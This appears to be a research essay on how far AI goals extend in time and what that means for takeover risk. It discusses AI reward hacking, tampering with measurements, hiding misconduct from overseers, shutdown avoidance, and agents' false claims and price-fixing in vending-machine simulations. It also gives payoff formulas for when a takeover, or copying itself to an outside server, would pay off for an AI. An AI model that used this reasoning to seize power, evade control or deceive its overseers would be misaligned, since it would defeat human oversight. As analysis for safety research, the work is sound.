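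Influence-seekers would start with longer-term goals than most reward-seekers, and their goals might become longer-term still. Once an influence-seeker is in use and its position is secure, it has little more to gain in the near term, so even a slight concern for its influence in later years could start to guide its decisions. Redwood Research also expects long-term goals to tend to win when an AI reflects, because an AI that wants only immediate reward has less reason to preserve that desire. This argument is more specific than a general appeal to reflection, but it works only if the AI already has some long-term goal, however weak.

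Developers could look for short-term goals with what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". They would give an AI full control of its weights and training inside an isolated computer system, and truthfully tell it so. An AI that wanted only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it expected developers to retrain it later. An AI with a longer-term goal would have a reason not to do so. The main difficulty is convincing the AI that it really has this control.

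### Experiments on how far goals extend

A brief search of the literature found no experiment that rewarded agents for results up to one date and then measured whether they cared about later results. Several similar studies measure skill, persistence or stated preferences instead.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether agents trained to reach nearby goals can also reach more distant ones. With some algorithms, training on nearby goals did make agents better at reaching distant ones, which would help developers who can only run short episodes. However, the experimenters gave the agents their goals, so the results don't show how long agents would pursue goals of their own.

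Longer training examples can also make an agent slower to stop. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent learned to use a computer from transcripts of earlier work. On one text-editing task, it succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds per attempt. An agent trained on transcripts up to twice as long succeeded in three of eight and averaged about 23 rounds. On another task, agents trained on the longer transcripts often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. This fits Carlsmith's idea that long training builds habits, but a habit of fiddling with the current task is quite different from caring about what happens next year.

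*Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 immediately and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of one to 60 months. A "hyperbolic" curve fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. On such a curve, the value of a delayed payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If a one-month delay cuts a payment's value by 5%, a 60-month delay leaves about 24% of the value on a hyperbolic curve, but under 5% on an exponential curve, where the value falls by 5% every month.

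*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that models discounted the future at one-eighth to one-third of the human rate. If those rates are per day, as is common in this kind of research, a typical person would value $1,000 in a year at about $170 today, while the models would value it at roughly $390 to $630. The models may have given patient answers simply because they learned from their training text that patience is sensible. This result does not link their preferences to the length of their training episodes.

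The order of training may also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that had learned to seek objects of certain shapes and colours in a maze kept some of their attraction to those objects after training on different ones. If the same is true of long-term and short-term goals, an AI that learned a long-term goal early could keep it through later training on short tasks, or keep an early short-term goal through later training on long tasks.

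Researchers could use a simulated business to test how far ahead agents' goals extend. They might train separate groups of agents whose last reward came after 30, 100 or 300 simulated days. They would then test each agent in a longer simulation, where it could invest money before its usual cut-off for a return that came only afterwards. If the 300-day agents were more willing to invest than the 30-day agents, this would support Carlsmith's intuition about long episodes. The agents would have to be unaware of the test, because one with a long-term goal might hide that goal by declining to invest.

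## How punishing short-term cheating can lengthen an AI's goals

In his 2022 reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano described how trying to stop an AI from cheating could give it a long-term goal. In his example, a company only wants to get good software soon.

### Software that looks good for an hour

Suppose a company wants an AI to write its code. It could use process-based feedback, which means reading the code, asking the AI to explain its decisions and rewarding whatever looks sensible on paper. Or it could use outcome-based feedback, where the reward depends on what happens after the AI acts. The company would then run the code, monitor the servers and see what users say in the first hour. Christiano thinks running an engineer's code is an extremely helpful way to judge it, especially when the engineer is too good for reviewers to assess on paper. Companies would therefore often feel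 pushed to reward outcomes.

An AI could also earn the same reward by making the first hour look good in other ways, such as hiding evidence of faults, faking users' reports or manipulating the users themselves. This is tampering, which means raising a measured score by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the task. Christiano thought small cases were likely and fairly harmless. He "wildly" guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

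Say the company discovers six weeks later that some glowing user reports were fake, because the users never came back. The obvious response is to label the incident as an example of what not to do and train the AI on it. This would quickly make such tampering rarer, but Christiano points out that the AI could have learned either of two lessons:

- not to tamper with the company's measurements;
- not to tamper with them in any way the company would catch later.

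An AI that learned the second lesson cares about what the company will find out in six weeks, even though its job was to write code that worked today, so it has a reason to keep people from discovering and correcting what it did. If the company then finds tampering that took a year to surface, and trains against that too, it may teach the AI to look a year ahead. Christiano fears that this could continue until the only failures left are those that people can't correct, because AIs have permanently taken power from them. He compares the process to overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples without learning what its developers intended.

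Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would be better than people at long-range planning, but an AI with ordinary foresight could still use its exceptional skill at short tasks, such as altering records, to avoid discovery. They also argued that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if the goal is connected to what training rewards. Late punishment creates such a connection, since an AI scores better if its goals include avoiding discovery next month.

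This explains why an AI's goals might get longer, but not how much longer. A check after six weeks, like the profit agent's yearly reward, can't show whether the AI cares about what happens afterward. Punishment might also teach an AI only to avoid the particular tricks the company has caught, without lengthening its goals.

### An illustration with 100 AIs

Christiano thought the same thing could happen without any training on the incidents. If 5% of AIs had long-term goals and the other 95% kept tampering, a company that removed the tamperers would select for those with long-term goals.

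In this example with made-up numbers, a company starts with 95 AIs that have short-term goals and tamper, and five that have long-term goals and wait, because discovery would ruin their plans. In each round, late checks remove an average of 60% of the remaining tamperers, leaving 38 after one round, about 15 after two, six after three and between two and three after four. All five AIs with long-term goals survive, so their share rises from 5% to about 45% after three rounds and 67% after four.

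This leaves out AIs that don't tamper. Honest AIs survive the checks as easily as patient ones, so the checks don't change the ratio of honest to patient AIs. The table shows what happens when some of the original 95 are honest.

| Honest AIs at the start | Tamperers at the start | Long-goal share after three rounds | After four rounds | Once no tamperers are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 45% | 67% | 100% |
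| 5 | 90 | 32% | 41% | 50% |
| 20 | 75 | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| 50 | 45 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Late checks work almost exactly as the company hopes when there are 50 honest AIs, but when there are none, the checks leave only AIs with long-term goals.

Honest AIs might be scarce by the time the checks began, because they lost out to AIs that faked a good first hour while the company rewarded only that hour. An AI with a long-term goal could avoid this disadvantage by tampering while nobody checked and stopping when the checks started.

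Small differences in performance also matter over many rounds. Suppose the company starts with 20 honest AIs and five patient ones, and the patient AIs get slightly higher scores because they occasionally tamper in ways nobody can discover. If the company therefore loses 10% of the honest AIs each round, the share of AIs with long-term goals reaches 42% after ten rounds and 67% after 20. But patient AIs could instead score lower. *Scheming AIs* suggests that an AI which performs well only for the sake of a later plan has to do extra reasoning, which may hurt its performance. If the company lost 10% of the patient AIs each round instead, their share would be about 3% after 20 rounds.

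The example also assumes that punished AIs are removed, but training changes a model's weights and might make a tamperer honest instead. If the company could turn every tamperer it caught into an honest AI, the long-goal share would stay at 5%. How much late checks favour long-term goals therefore depends mainly on what AIs learn from punishment when it doesn't remove them.

### Going back to edit old rewards

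Carlsmith also warns that developers could inadvertently "extend the episode" by going back to a finished episode and changing its reward. If an AI wants the reward recorded for its work to be high, and developers sometimes edit these rewards later, the AI may come to want a high reward that nobody ever edits. It would then have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, even if each task lasted only an hour.

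This follows from his definition of an episode. If a company scores an AI's code after an hour but lowers the score when it finds a problem six weeks later, the episode lasts at least six weeks. If the company never stops making such corrections, the AI's score never becomes final.

A company could make every reward final after 90 days. This would limit how far ahead training directly pushed the AI to look, but the company would have to leave any tampering it discovered later out of its training data.

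The company could also use late checks only to measure how well its AIs were doing, and never train on the results. In a related online discussion, one participant argued that an AI wouldn't game measurements it had never been trained on. Another replied that an AI told to follow instructions might naturally learn to do whatever the person giving them would rate highly, and so might try to influence later ratings too. The company would also have to resist using the late checks to choose which AIs to keep, since that would bring back the selection in the example.

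### Whether companies would let this happen

A commenter objected that Christiano's story requires companies to ignore the danger he describes. If researchers warned of it and nobody listened, this would presumably be because everything seemed to be going well. To keep up that appearance, the AIs would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, which sounds very difficult even for a superhuman AI. The commenter expected people to notice some of the damage and become alarmed.

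Competition might instead lead companies to take a risk they understood. But the commenter thought this also required very good concealment, because company leaders would have to believe that tampering wouldn't hurt their profits, either directly or through regulators.

Christiano agreed that tampering would probably cost companies money, and he didn't expect an AI to be so good at it "until it was trained to be". But he thought companies could quickly train away any problem common enough to affect their profits. On this view, companies would fix tampering quickly because it costs them money, and the quick fix might teach AIs to hide their tampering.

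He thought companies would probably adopt a better solution if a fairly easy one existed. Otherwise, he expected strong pressure to keep training away each visible problem. The organisations most willing to accept the risk would move ahead, and others would reason that someone else would do it anyway. He thought there was a good chance things would work out, but also a real chance people would get this wrong even if the problem turned out to be easy.

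#### Who pays for the damage

Another commenter compared the situation to climate change, where governments and companies have acted slowly despite decades of evidence. The original objector replied that most of the harm from emissions falls on people other than the polluter. To the objector, using a misaligned AI seemed more like hiring a dishonest employee or tolerating bad accounting. Both are serious risks to the company itself, and companies take expensive precautions against them.

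The defender of the climate comparison thought that this would change once AIs could pretend to be safe. Suppose AIs start committing something like accounting fraud, and companies find that punishment makes it stop. Regulators then require every company to do the same, and reported failures fall. Some AIs still get caught, but people blame an imperfect technique rather than distrusting all AIs, just as one famous fraud doesn't make them distrust everyone they know. Meanwhile, AIs gain control of more of the economy, until they have enough to do catastrophic damage.

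The commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each user benefits from a quick treatment but everyone shares the harm from resistant bacteria. This answers the objection about perfect concealment fairly well, because the AIs only have to hide enough cheating for companies to think that punishing it works. But the comparison holds only if punishment mostly produces concealment. If it mostly produces honesty, employers' ordinary interest in avoiding fraud would do a lot to protect everyone else.

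#### Dividing the work among several AIs

Barak's answer was to have different AIs write, review and test the code, each with its own objective, instead of relying on one AI with a broad goal. A company's leaders could turn a distant aim into simple measures, such as how quickly a website responds. Barak also doubted that a company should keep training its AIs on how well they did at work, and preferred to keep them "disinterested" in how it used their code.

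Christiano agreed that companies would probably use many AIs to check one another. But an AI that gets credit for finding serious bugs has a reason to exaggerate them, and if the company later discovered the exaggeration and trained against it, that would again introduce longer-term goals. He compared the company to people who know nothing about software trying to supervise senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. In his view, people usually get good results from experts by building up trust over long periods rather than by judging arguments between them. He could accept a 75% chance that this wouldn't be a problem under current methods, but thought 99% would be hard to defend.

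### How often models cheat now

Recent tests support Christiano's premise that models will cheat when cheating looks like the easier way to score well. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading coding models 20 difficult tasks in an environment designed to keep the answers out of reach. Nearly every model tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers were available. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating and counted attempts to cheat, so the results don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

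ImpossibleBench uses coding tasks that no model can pass honestly. Leading models cheated on them up to 76% of the time, and stronger models generally cheated more, according to *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026). This is also an extreme case, since the models could only cheat or fail.

Developers can't safely ignore short-term cheating, because *Truthgate* (2026) cites evidence that cheating learned in real coding environments can lead to broader misbehaviour. But some of it is likely to go undetected. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a test using 517 records of agents' work and 54 kinds of cheating, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of only 63%, close to the 60% in the illustration. Newer models may do better, and a company that waits for the consequences has more evidence than a model reading a record.

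### Whether penalties produce honesty or concealment

The most encouraging result comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), which found that penalizing detected cheating reduced cheating while the model kept improving at the real task. As the penalty increased, a small Qwen model's cheating rate also fell on programming problems outside the training tasks, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another. If the model had learned only to avoid cheating on its training tasks, these rates would probably have changed much less.

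However, the researchers could check during training whether the model had really done the task. Christiano's company can't, so it finds out weeks later.

When developers have to rely on an imperfect detector, the results vary widely. *hacktrace* (2026) compared penalties based on two detectors, each at two penalty sizes. After long training with the larger penalty, measured cheating was zero with the first detector and 50.9% with the second. With a penalty half as large, the first detector did worse than the second. Even in the run with no measured cheating, the model solved only 21.3% of the tasks without cheating, so that result partly reflects honest failures.

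Some cheating may persist after punishment because the penalty is too small. If a successful cheat earns one point and the penalty for getting caught is half a point, a model that gets caught still scores higher than one that fails honestly and gets zero. Persistent cheating therefore may not mean that the model has learned to hide it.

There is also evidence that models move on to new tricks. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* cites a 2024 finding that training against easy forms of cheating led models to develop subtler ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studied models trained for counselling and creative writing. Retraining the automatic judge on tricks already discovered didn't prevent cheating. Adding and updating penalties throughout training worked better, but could only address a trick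 after the model had started using it.

These results make Christiano's second lesson plausible, but a subtler trick doesn't imply a longer-term goal. A model might switch tricks because the old one stopped earning reward, without considering whether anyone would discover the new one next month. *Countdown-Code* and *hacktrace* also penalized cheating during training, so neither tested what happens when a company punishes an AI weeks after it cheats.

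Christiano thought researchers could probably measure whether models had stopped tampering or had only learned to pass their developers' checks. They could punish one group of models immediately for tampering and another only after a long delay, then give both groups a chance to tamper when later discovery seemed impossible. If the second group tampered much more, late punishment had probably taught it to avoid discovery. Carlsmith warns that if developers simply train away bad behaviour revealed by a test, they could produce an AI that manipulates its reward only when it thinks humans won't find out later.

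## How the length of a goal changes the payoff from seeking power

An AI that has learned to care only about the next six weeks, or the next year, has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it expects to gain from one within that time. A simple model shows how the expected gain depends on the length of the AI's goal, the speed of a takeover and the chance of success. The model's numbers are illustrative.

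### A bid for power before a deadline

Suppose the profit agent cares about profit only until day H. It can keep doing its job and earn 1 unit a day, or it can stop working and make a bid for power, which earns nothing for t days. If the bid then succeeds, which has probability p, the agent earns m units a day until day H. If the bid fails, the agent earns nothing more.

Ordinary work earns H units in total. The bid earns an average of pm(H − t), because a successful agent has H − t days left to use its power. The bid is therefore better when pm(H − t) > H. If pm is greater than 1, this is the same as:

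H > pmt / (pm − 1)

Suppose power would let the agent earn ten times as much (m = 10) and a bid for power has a 50% chance of success. If a takeover takes 180 days, the bid raises the agent's expected earnings only if its goal lasts more than 225 days, so a one-year goal is long enough but a six-month goal isn't. If a takeover takes only ten days, the threshold falls to 12.5 days, and even an agent that cared only about this month's profit would have a reason to try.

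If the chance of success is 10%, however, no goal is long enough to make a bid for power worthwhile. The agent gets ten times as much per day if it succeeds, but only one bid in ten does, so on average it gets no more per day after the bid than it would have by working, and it never makes up for the t days it lost.

Putting a deadline on an AI's goal protects people only if takeover is slow, so a one-year limit would help little if an AI could seize power in two weeks. But a long-term goal isn't enough to make an AI try to seize power, since even an AI that cares about profit forever should still decline to try if the odds of success are poor enough.

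The incentive also fades as a fixed deadline approaches. With a threshold of 225 days, an agent with a one-year goal has a reason to bid for power only during the first 140 days. The pension fund manager whose goal always covers the next ten years would never lose that reason.

### What failure costs

So far, a failed bid costs the agent only its future earnings. It might care about other losses too, such as damage to the company. If failure costs an extra F units, the threshold becomes:

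H > (pmt + (1 − p)F) / (pm − 1)

With a 50% chance of success and F = 1,000, the threshold rises from 225 days to 350 for the slow takeover, and from 12.5 days to 137.5 for the fast one. The table shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, still with m = 10.

| Goal horizon | Ten-day takeover | Ten-day takeover, failure costs 1,000 | 180-day takeover | 180-day takeover, failure costs 1,000 |
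|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 86% | Never pays | Never pays |
| One year | 10.3% | 30% | 19.7% | 48% |
| Ten years | 10.0% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| No limit | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Extending the goal from one year to ten greatly increases the payoff from the slow takeover, but extending it from ten years to forever adds very little. This weakens the counterargument that buyers have no use for indefinite goals, because goals of five or ten years could supply most of the incentive to seize power. The result assumes that power is worth a constant ten units a day. If an AI could reinvest what it gained and keep growing for centuries, an indefinite goal would add much more.

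A longer goal can also make it worthwhile to wait. If an agent with a ten-year goal bids for power today, with an even chance of success and a takeover that lasts 180 days, it earns 17,350 units on average. If a year of ordinary work would raise its chance to 90%, waiting would raise that average to 28,310. An agent with a one-year goal can't wait that long, because its goal would be over. Carlsmith's 2021 report makes the related point that longer goals more easily justify temporary sacrifices, such as appearing well aligned in order to be deployed.

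### Discounting instead of a deadline

An AI's concern for the future might fade gradually instead of stopping on a set date. The discount factor γ in the formula for an action's return can also represent this, by making each day's results count γ times as much as the previous day's.

With no deadline, ordinary work is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the bid is worth pmγᵗ/(1 − γ), so the bid is better when pmγᵗ > 1. If m = 10, the chance of success is even (p = 0.5) and the takeover takes 180 days (t = 180), γ must be above about 0.991. The weight the AI gives to future results must then take at least 78 days to halve. For a ten-day takeover, a halving time of a little over four days is enough.

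An indefinite goal can therefore be fairly safe if the AI discounts steeply. An AI that cared about profit forever, but half as much with each month of delay, would have no reason to attempt the 180-day takeover. The models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* seemed to discount less steeply. If their discount rates were per day, an outcome would have to be delayed by roughly nine to 18 months before they valued it half as much.

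My model assumes that nobody interrupts the agent's ordinary work. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, adds the risk that humans shut the agent down. At each step the agent earns 1 unit and faces a probability s of shutdown. It can remove this risk by taking over, at a one-off cost. Takeover doesn't increase what the agent earns per step, but it still pays if the cost is below:

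γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

If γ is 0.99 and s is 1%, takeover is worth 99 steps' reward, before subtracting any losses from the takeover itself, and cooperation is worth about 50. The agent would give up almost 49 steps' reward to be safe from shutdown. If γ is 0.5, it wouldn't take over even if it lost nothing by doing so, however likely shutdown was at each step. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront humans by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it.

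This conclusion depends on takeover always succeeding. If it succeeded half the time and failure meant shutdown, takeover would be worth 49.5 units, slightly less than cooperation, and the patient agent would not attempt it even if it gave up nothing to try. If humans then became nervous and raised the risk of shutdown to 5% per step, cooperation would be worth only about 17 units and takeover would look attractive again. A threat of shutdown meant to keep an AI under control can therefore give it a reason to attempt takeover first.

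### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Power is obviously useful to an agent that wants profit. Several researchers have tried to prove that it is useful for most goals, including ones nobody has thought of. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems. They apply to an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always makes the best possible choice.

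They define the agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off is stuck in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states can get the higher of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

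Turner and colleagues work out what "most" goals favour by shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose going left leads to one set of options, while going right leads to a matching set plus some extra ones. Whenever the rewards make left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. At least as many shuffles therefore favour right as favour left, which is a weaker claim than saying that almost every goal favours right.

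This result holds for every discount factor, but it requires the two sets of options to match step by step, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to satisfy. Their results for more ordinary environments assume a discount factor (γ) of 1. Such an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so it considers only where it ends up. Being switched off is usually one of many places it could end up, so most shuffles of the rewards give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

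An agent's tendency to avoid shutdown can depend heavily on its patience. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or enter a corridor that leads to nine other permanent states. If γ is 1, being switched off is best in only one shuffle in ten. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the switched-off state with the corridor itself, and each is better in half of the shuffles, so this myopic agent has no tendency to avoid shutdown.

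The theorems establish less about agents that are patient but still discount the future slightly (γ just below 1). Turner and colleagues prove that an action leading to strictly more power when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They don't show whether such actions are usually optimal at those values of γ. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, which is the claim that matters most for takeover. They also caution that trained agents rarely behave optimally and that their results don't prove superintelligent AIs will seek power. Turner has since called the focus on optimal behaviour a misleading way to think about alignment.

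*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops discounting and lets an agent have any preferences about final outcomes, which makes goals with deadlines easier to model. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more or less likely. If a resource widens this range in every direction, almost any agent with preferences will accept at least a small risk to get it. Power that arrives after a deadline doesn't widen the range of outcomes the agent cares about, so the agent has no reason to take a risk for it.

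But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. The paper proves that in many situations no general notion of power can rank an agent's options, and it concludes that the concept of power has limited value for predicting behaviour. According to the paper, predictions should be better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, so the concept may be more informative about successful takeovers than about ordinary requests for a bigger budget.

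### Why critics doubt the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that these theorems do little to show that AIs will disempower humanity. His latest paper making this case, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), raises three objections. It appears to be an updated version of his *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which listed five, because the two share much of their text.

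One objection is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas a catastrophe requires an AI to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

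He also thinks the threat in the theorems is too easy to remove. Suppose developers replace the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so developers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. If that is absurd because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict how agents would respond to shutdown.

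Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, we can infer little about the goals training will produce from the number of shuffled goals that favour avoiding shutdown. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a similar point: most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is a poor reason to expect a particular car not to work.

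Turner and colleagues add in the earlier paper that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers' choices or an AI's morals. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that creates no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

Because of these objections, the theorems shouldn't count as a forecast. The objections weaken the payoff model much less, because it starts from one known goal and doesn't depend on most goals favouring power. If an AI wants profit, it doesn't matter what it would have wanted after a shuffle. But the bank robbery objection still applies to the model, because the model gives the agent a single goal and no scruples.

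### Goals that are easy to satisfy

An agent that wants as much profit as possible can always use more power, but one that wants only $5 million, and expects to earn it by ordinary work, gains almost nothing from earning ten times as much. In the model, the second agent's m is close to 1, so takeover isn't worthwhile over any period.

Modest goals don't completely remove the incentive to seek power. In 2014, Bostrom described an AI told to make at least one paperclip. The AI makes one but can't be certain that it has succeeded, so it takes over the world to keep checking and to make spares.

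Suppose this AI is 99.9% sure of having its paperclip, and that controlling the world would make it 99.999% sure. If a failed takeover meant losing the paperclip, the attempt would need a better than 99.9% chance of success to be worth making. If failure left the AI's chances of having the paperclip unchanged, even a small chance of success would be enough. Carlsmith likewise concludes from the example that a goal which needs few resources can still motivate takeover when the AI would give up almost nothing by attempting it.

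Bostrom's AI wants a limited number of paperclips, but its goal has no deadline, so it still has a reason to keep checking that it has succeeded. A deadline would remove that reason. An AI that wants a paperclip to exist on Friday has no reason to keep checking on Saturday.

### Moral inhibitions

An AI might also object to the acts needed to gain power, such as lying to its developers. Suppose it treats these acts as a loss of 10,000 units, whether or not the takeover succeeds. For the 180-day takeover with an even chance of success, the threshold rises from 225 days to 2,725 days (about seven and a half years). That would deter an agent with a one-year goal but not one with a ten-year goal.

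If the benefits of power keep adding up over time, they will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty when the goal is long enough. They can't outweigh a strict rule against lying or killing, but an AI might find a way around the rule. Carlsmith mentions an AI that is constrained against killing but not against designing another system to kill.

Saklakov models an aligned AI as one that places an effectively infinite penalty on takeover. Such an AI therefore never attempts a takeover, but this assumes that training can produce so strong an objection, which is the difficult part.

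Thorstad is more hopeful because language models understand morality fairly well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do when it had a lot to gain. His own 2024 paper distinguishes understanding that something is wrong from being motivated not to do it.

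### The case for trade and compromise

The payoff from takeover also depends on what an AI could get peacefully. Matthew Barnett works at Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI models, and generally favours faster AI development. He argues that even an AI able to take over might do better by trading with people and getting rich legally. A takeover could fail, the AI could be exposed while recruiting allies, and conflict destroys things both sides could have used.

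In the model, this means raising the earnings from ordinary work. Suppose lawful trade lets the agent earn 3 units a day instead of 1. For the 180-day takeover with an even chance of success, the threshold goal length doubles from 225 days to 450. If trade earns 5 units a day or more, no goal is long enough to justify attempting the takeover.

Barnett adds that takeover doesn't necessarily become more attractive as it gets easier, because its advantage over compromise may shrink at the same time. An AI that would probably win a fight could presumably negotiate better terms without fighting. He also points out that his own values differ at least somewhat from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him.

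That comparison is less reassuring for an AI much stronger than everyone else combined. *AGI & War* argues that trade is attractive today because people produce most economic value, so harming them destroys wealth. If AIs did nearly all the work, an AI would lose much less by harming people in a takeover.

The two sides could also fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. *Will AI and humanity go to war* uses a standard theory of war to argue that two causes of conflict are especially likely between AIs and humans. One is that they might misjudge each other's strength, since AI capabilities are hard to measure. In an example from a related online discussion, an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning, while humans put their own chance at 50%. Each side would then demand more than the other was willing to give.

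The other cause is a commitment problem, where neither side can trust the other to keep a deal. An AI that is quickly getting stronger may promise to share power but later have good reason to break that promise. It has a lot to lose by cheating if it expects decades of profitable trade, but very little if its goal ends next week. So although a short goal makes a slow takeover pointless, it also weakens the AI's incentive to keep promises.

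Some peaceful alternatives to seizing power appeal only to AIs with long-term goals. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an AI could expand beyond Earth instead of competing for control of it, and that cooperating with people might be the fastest way to start. This is speculative, and an AI that cares only about this year's profit would have no use for a factory on the Moon. An AI with goals long-term enough to want one might stop cooperating once it no longer needed human help.

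Barnett's argument is a reason to think takeover is less likely to be the best plan, especially for AIs that have rivals and still depend on people. He acknowledges that it doesn't cover a peaceful transfer, in which people gradually hand control to AIs. Such a transfer could leave people unable to take control back.

### When takeover is not easy

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, in many different ways and with a very high chance of success. If this is true, most of the complications above hardly matter. With a two-day takeover, a 99% chance of success and m = 10, seizing power pays off for any goal longer than about 2.2 days. The AI would have little reason to worry about failure, and if it objected to one method, it could use another.

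When an attempt to seize power is much less certain to succeed, we can't expect an AI to try just because it has some use for power. Carlsmith's other factors also matter, such as how bad failure would be and how good the best peaceful option is. He makes the same point about people. Most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, but most don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because the odds are too poor.

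Inhibitions also work better when an AI has few routes to power. If it could take over only by hacking data centres or lying to people, a strong aversion to those acts might be enough to stop it, even if its developers had shaped its other motives only roughly. Carlsmith hopes that AIs at this stage could do useful work on alignment and security before more capable ones arrive.

One critic replied online that such AIs would probably place almost no value on any future in which humans kept control. They might therefore choose plans that looked harmless while gradually shifting the balance of power. This is a serious worry about AIs with long-term goals, because they can wait for such plans to work. An AI whose goal ends in a month has much less to gain from slowly improving its position.

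It could still have a reason to seek smaller amounts of power. Suppose an agent could copy itself to a server its developers don't control, and that doing so would take five days, succeed 95% of the time and raise its earnings by half. By the same formula, copying itself would be worthwhile for any goal longer than about 17 days. Agents could therefore have reasons to evade control in limited ways long before they had reason to attempt a takeover.

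## How AI agents have behaved when given long-running objectives

Tests of AI-run businesses give some evidence of whether agents seek small advantages they shouldn't have. Researchers have put agents in charge of simulated and real businesses for a month to a year, told them to make money, and recorded how they treated customers, suppliers and rivals.

### A year of emails between competitors

Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has one agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents (usually four) run rival businesses at the same location. Each agent starts with $500, owes a fee of $2 a day, and drops out if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. Each is scored on its own profit. The agents can see each other's prices and stock, send each other private emails, and transfer money or goods.

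*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 of these simulated years. The agents ran on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their instructions were to run a profitable business, and neither allowed nor forbade deception or collusion.

Li and colleagues judged each email by its content, so a proposal to fix prices counted as misconduct even if the rival ignored it. They did not count joint orders to meet a supplier's minimum or ordinary competition, such as matching a rival's price.

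| Kind of misconduct | What counted | Share of flagged emails |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Statements that the simulator's records or the email itself contradicted | About 65% |
| Collusion | Proposing or hinting at joint control of retail prices, territories or output | About 21% |
| Manipulation and threats | Misleading pressure, exploiting a rival's difficulties, or threatening harm | About 14% |

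Misconduct appeared in 12.6% of the emails. False claims appeared in about 8% of all emails and collusion in fewer than 3%. Every simulated year included some misconduct, and 59 of the 79 agents committed it at least once.

In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 complained to a rival that low prices were reducing everyone's profits. It proposed that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water, and offered to share its supplier contacts. In its earlier reasoning, it had listed this price-fixing email alongside the routine tasks of placing a supply order and checking its balance.

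The researchers removed the names of the models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did the first round of classification. It also picked out factual claims, which a program checked against the simulator's records. Finally, it read the sender's reasoning for signs of intent. Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with judges from Google and OpenAI, which flagged 11.5% and 10.4% of emails. All three judges flagged only 7.4%.

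The true rate could also be higher than 12.6%. One of the researchers labelled 50 emails by hand and considered seven of them misconduct, but the first round of classification caught only four of those. Seven emails are too few to estimate the error well, and the same researcher had written the definitions.

### Deliberate misconduct and honest mistakes

Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues could read some of the reasoning behind 131 emails with false claims, and they did not find a confirmed intention to deceive in any of them. For the other kinds of misconduct, they confirmed bad intent in 33 of 87 cases, mostly collusion. These are minimum figures, because the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning. They also found 69 emails that had seemed innocent but whose senders knew they were misrepresenting something.

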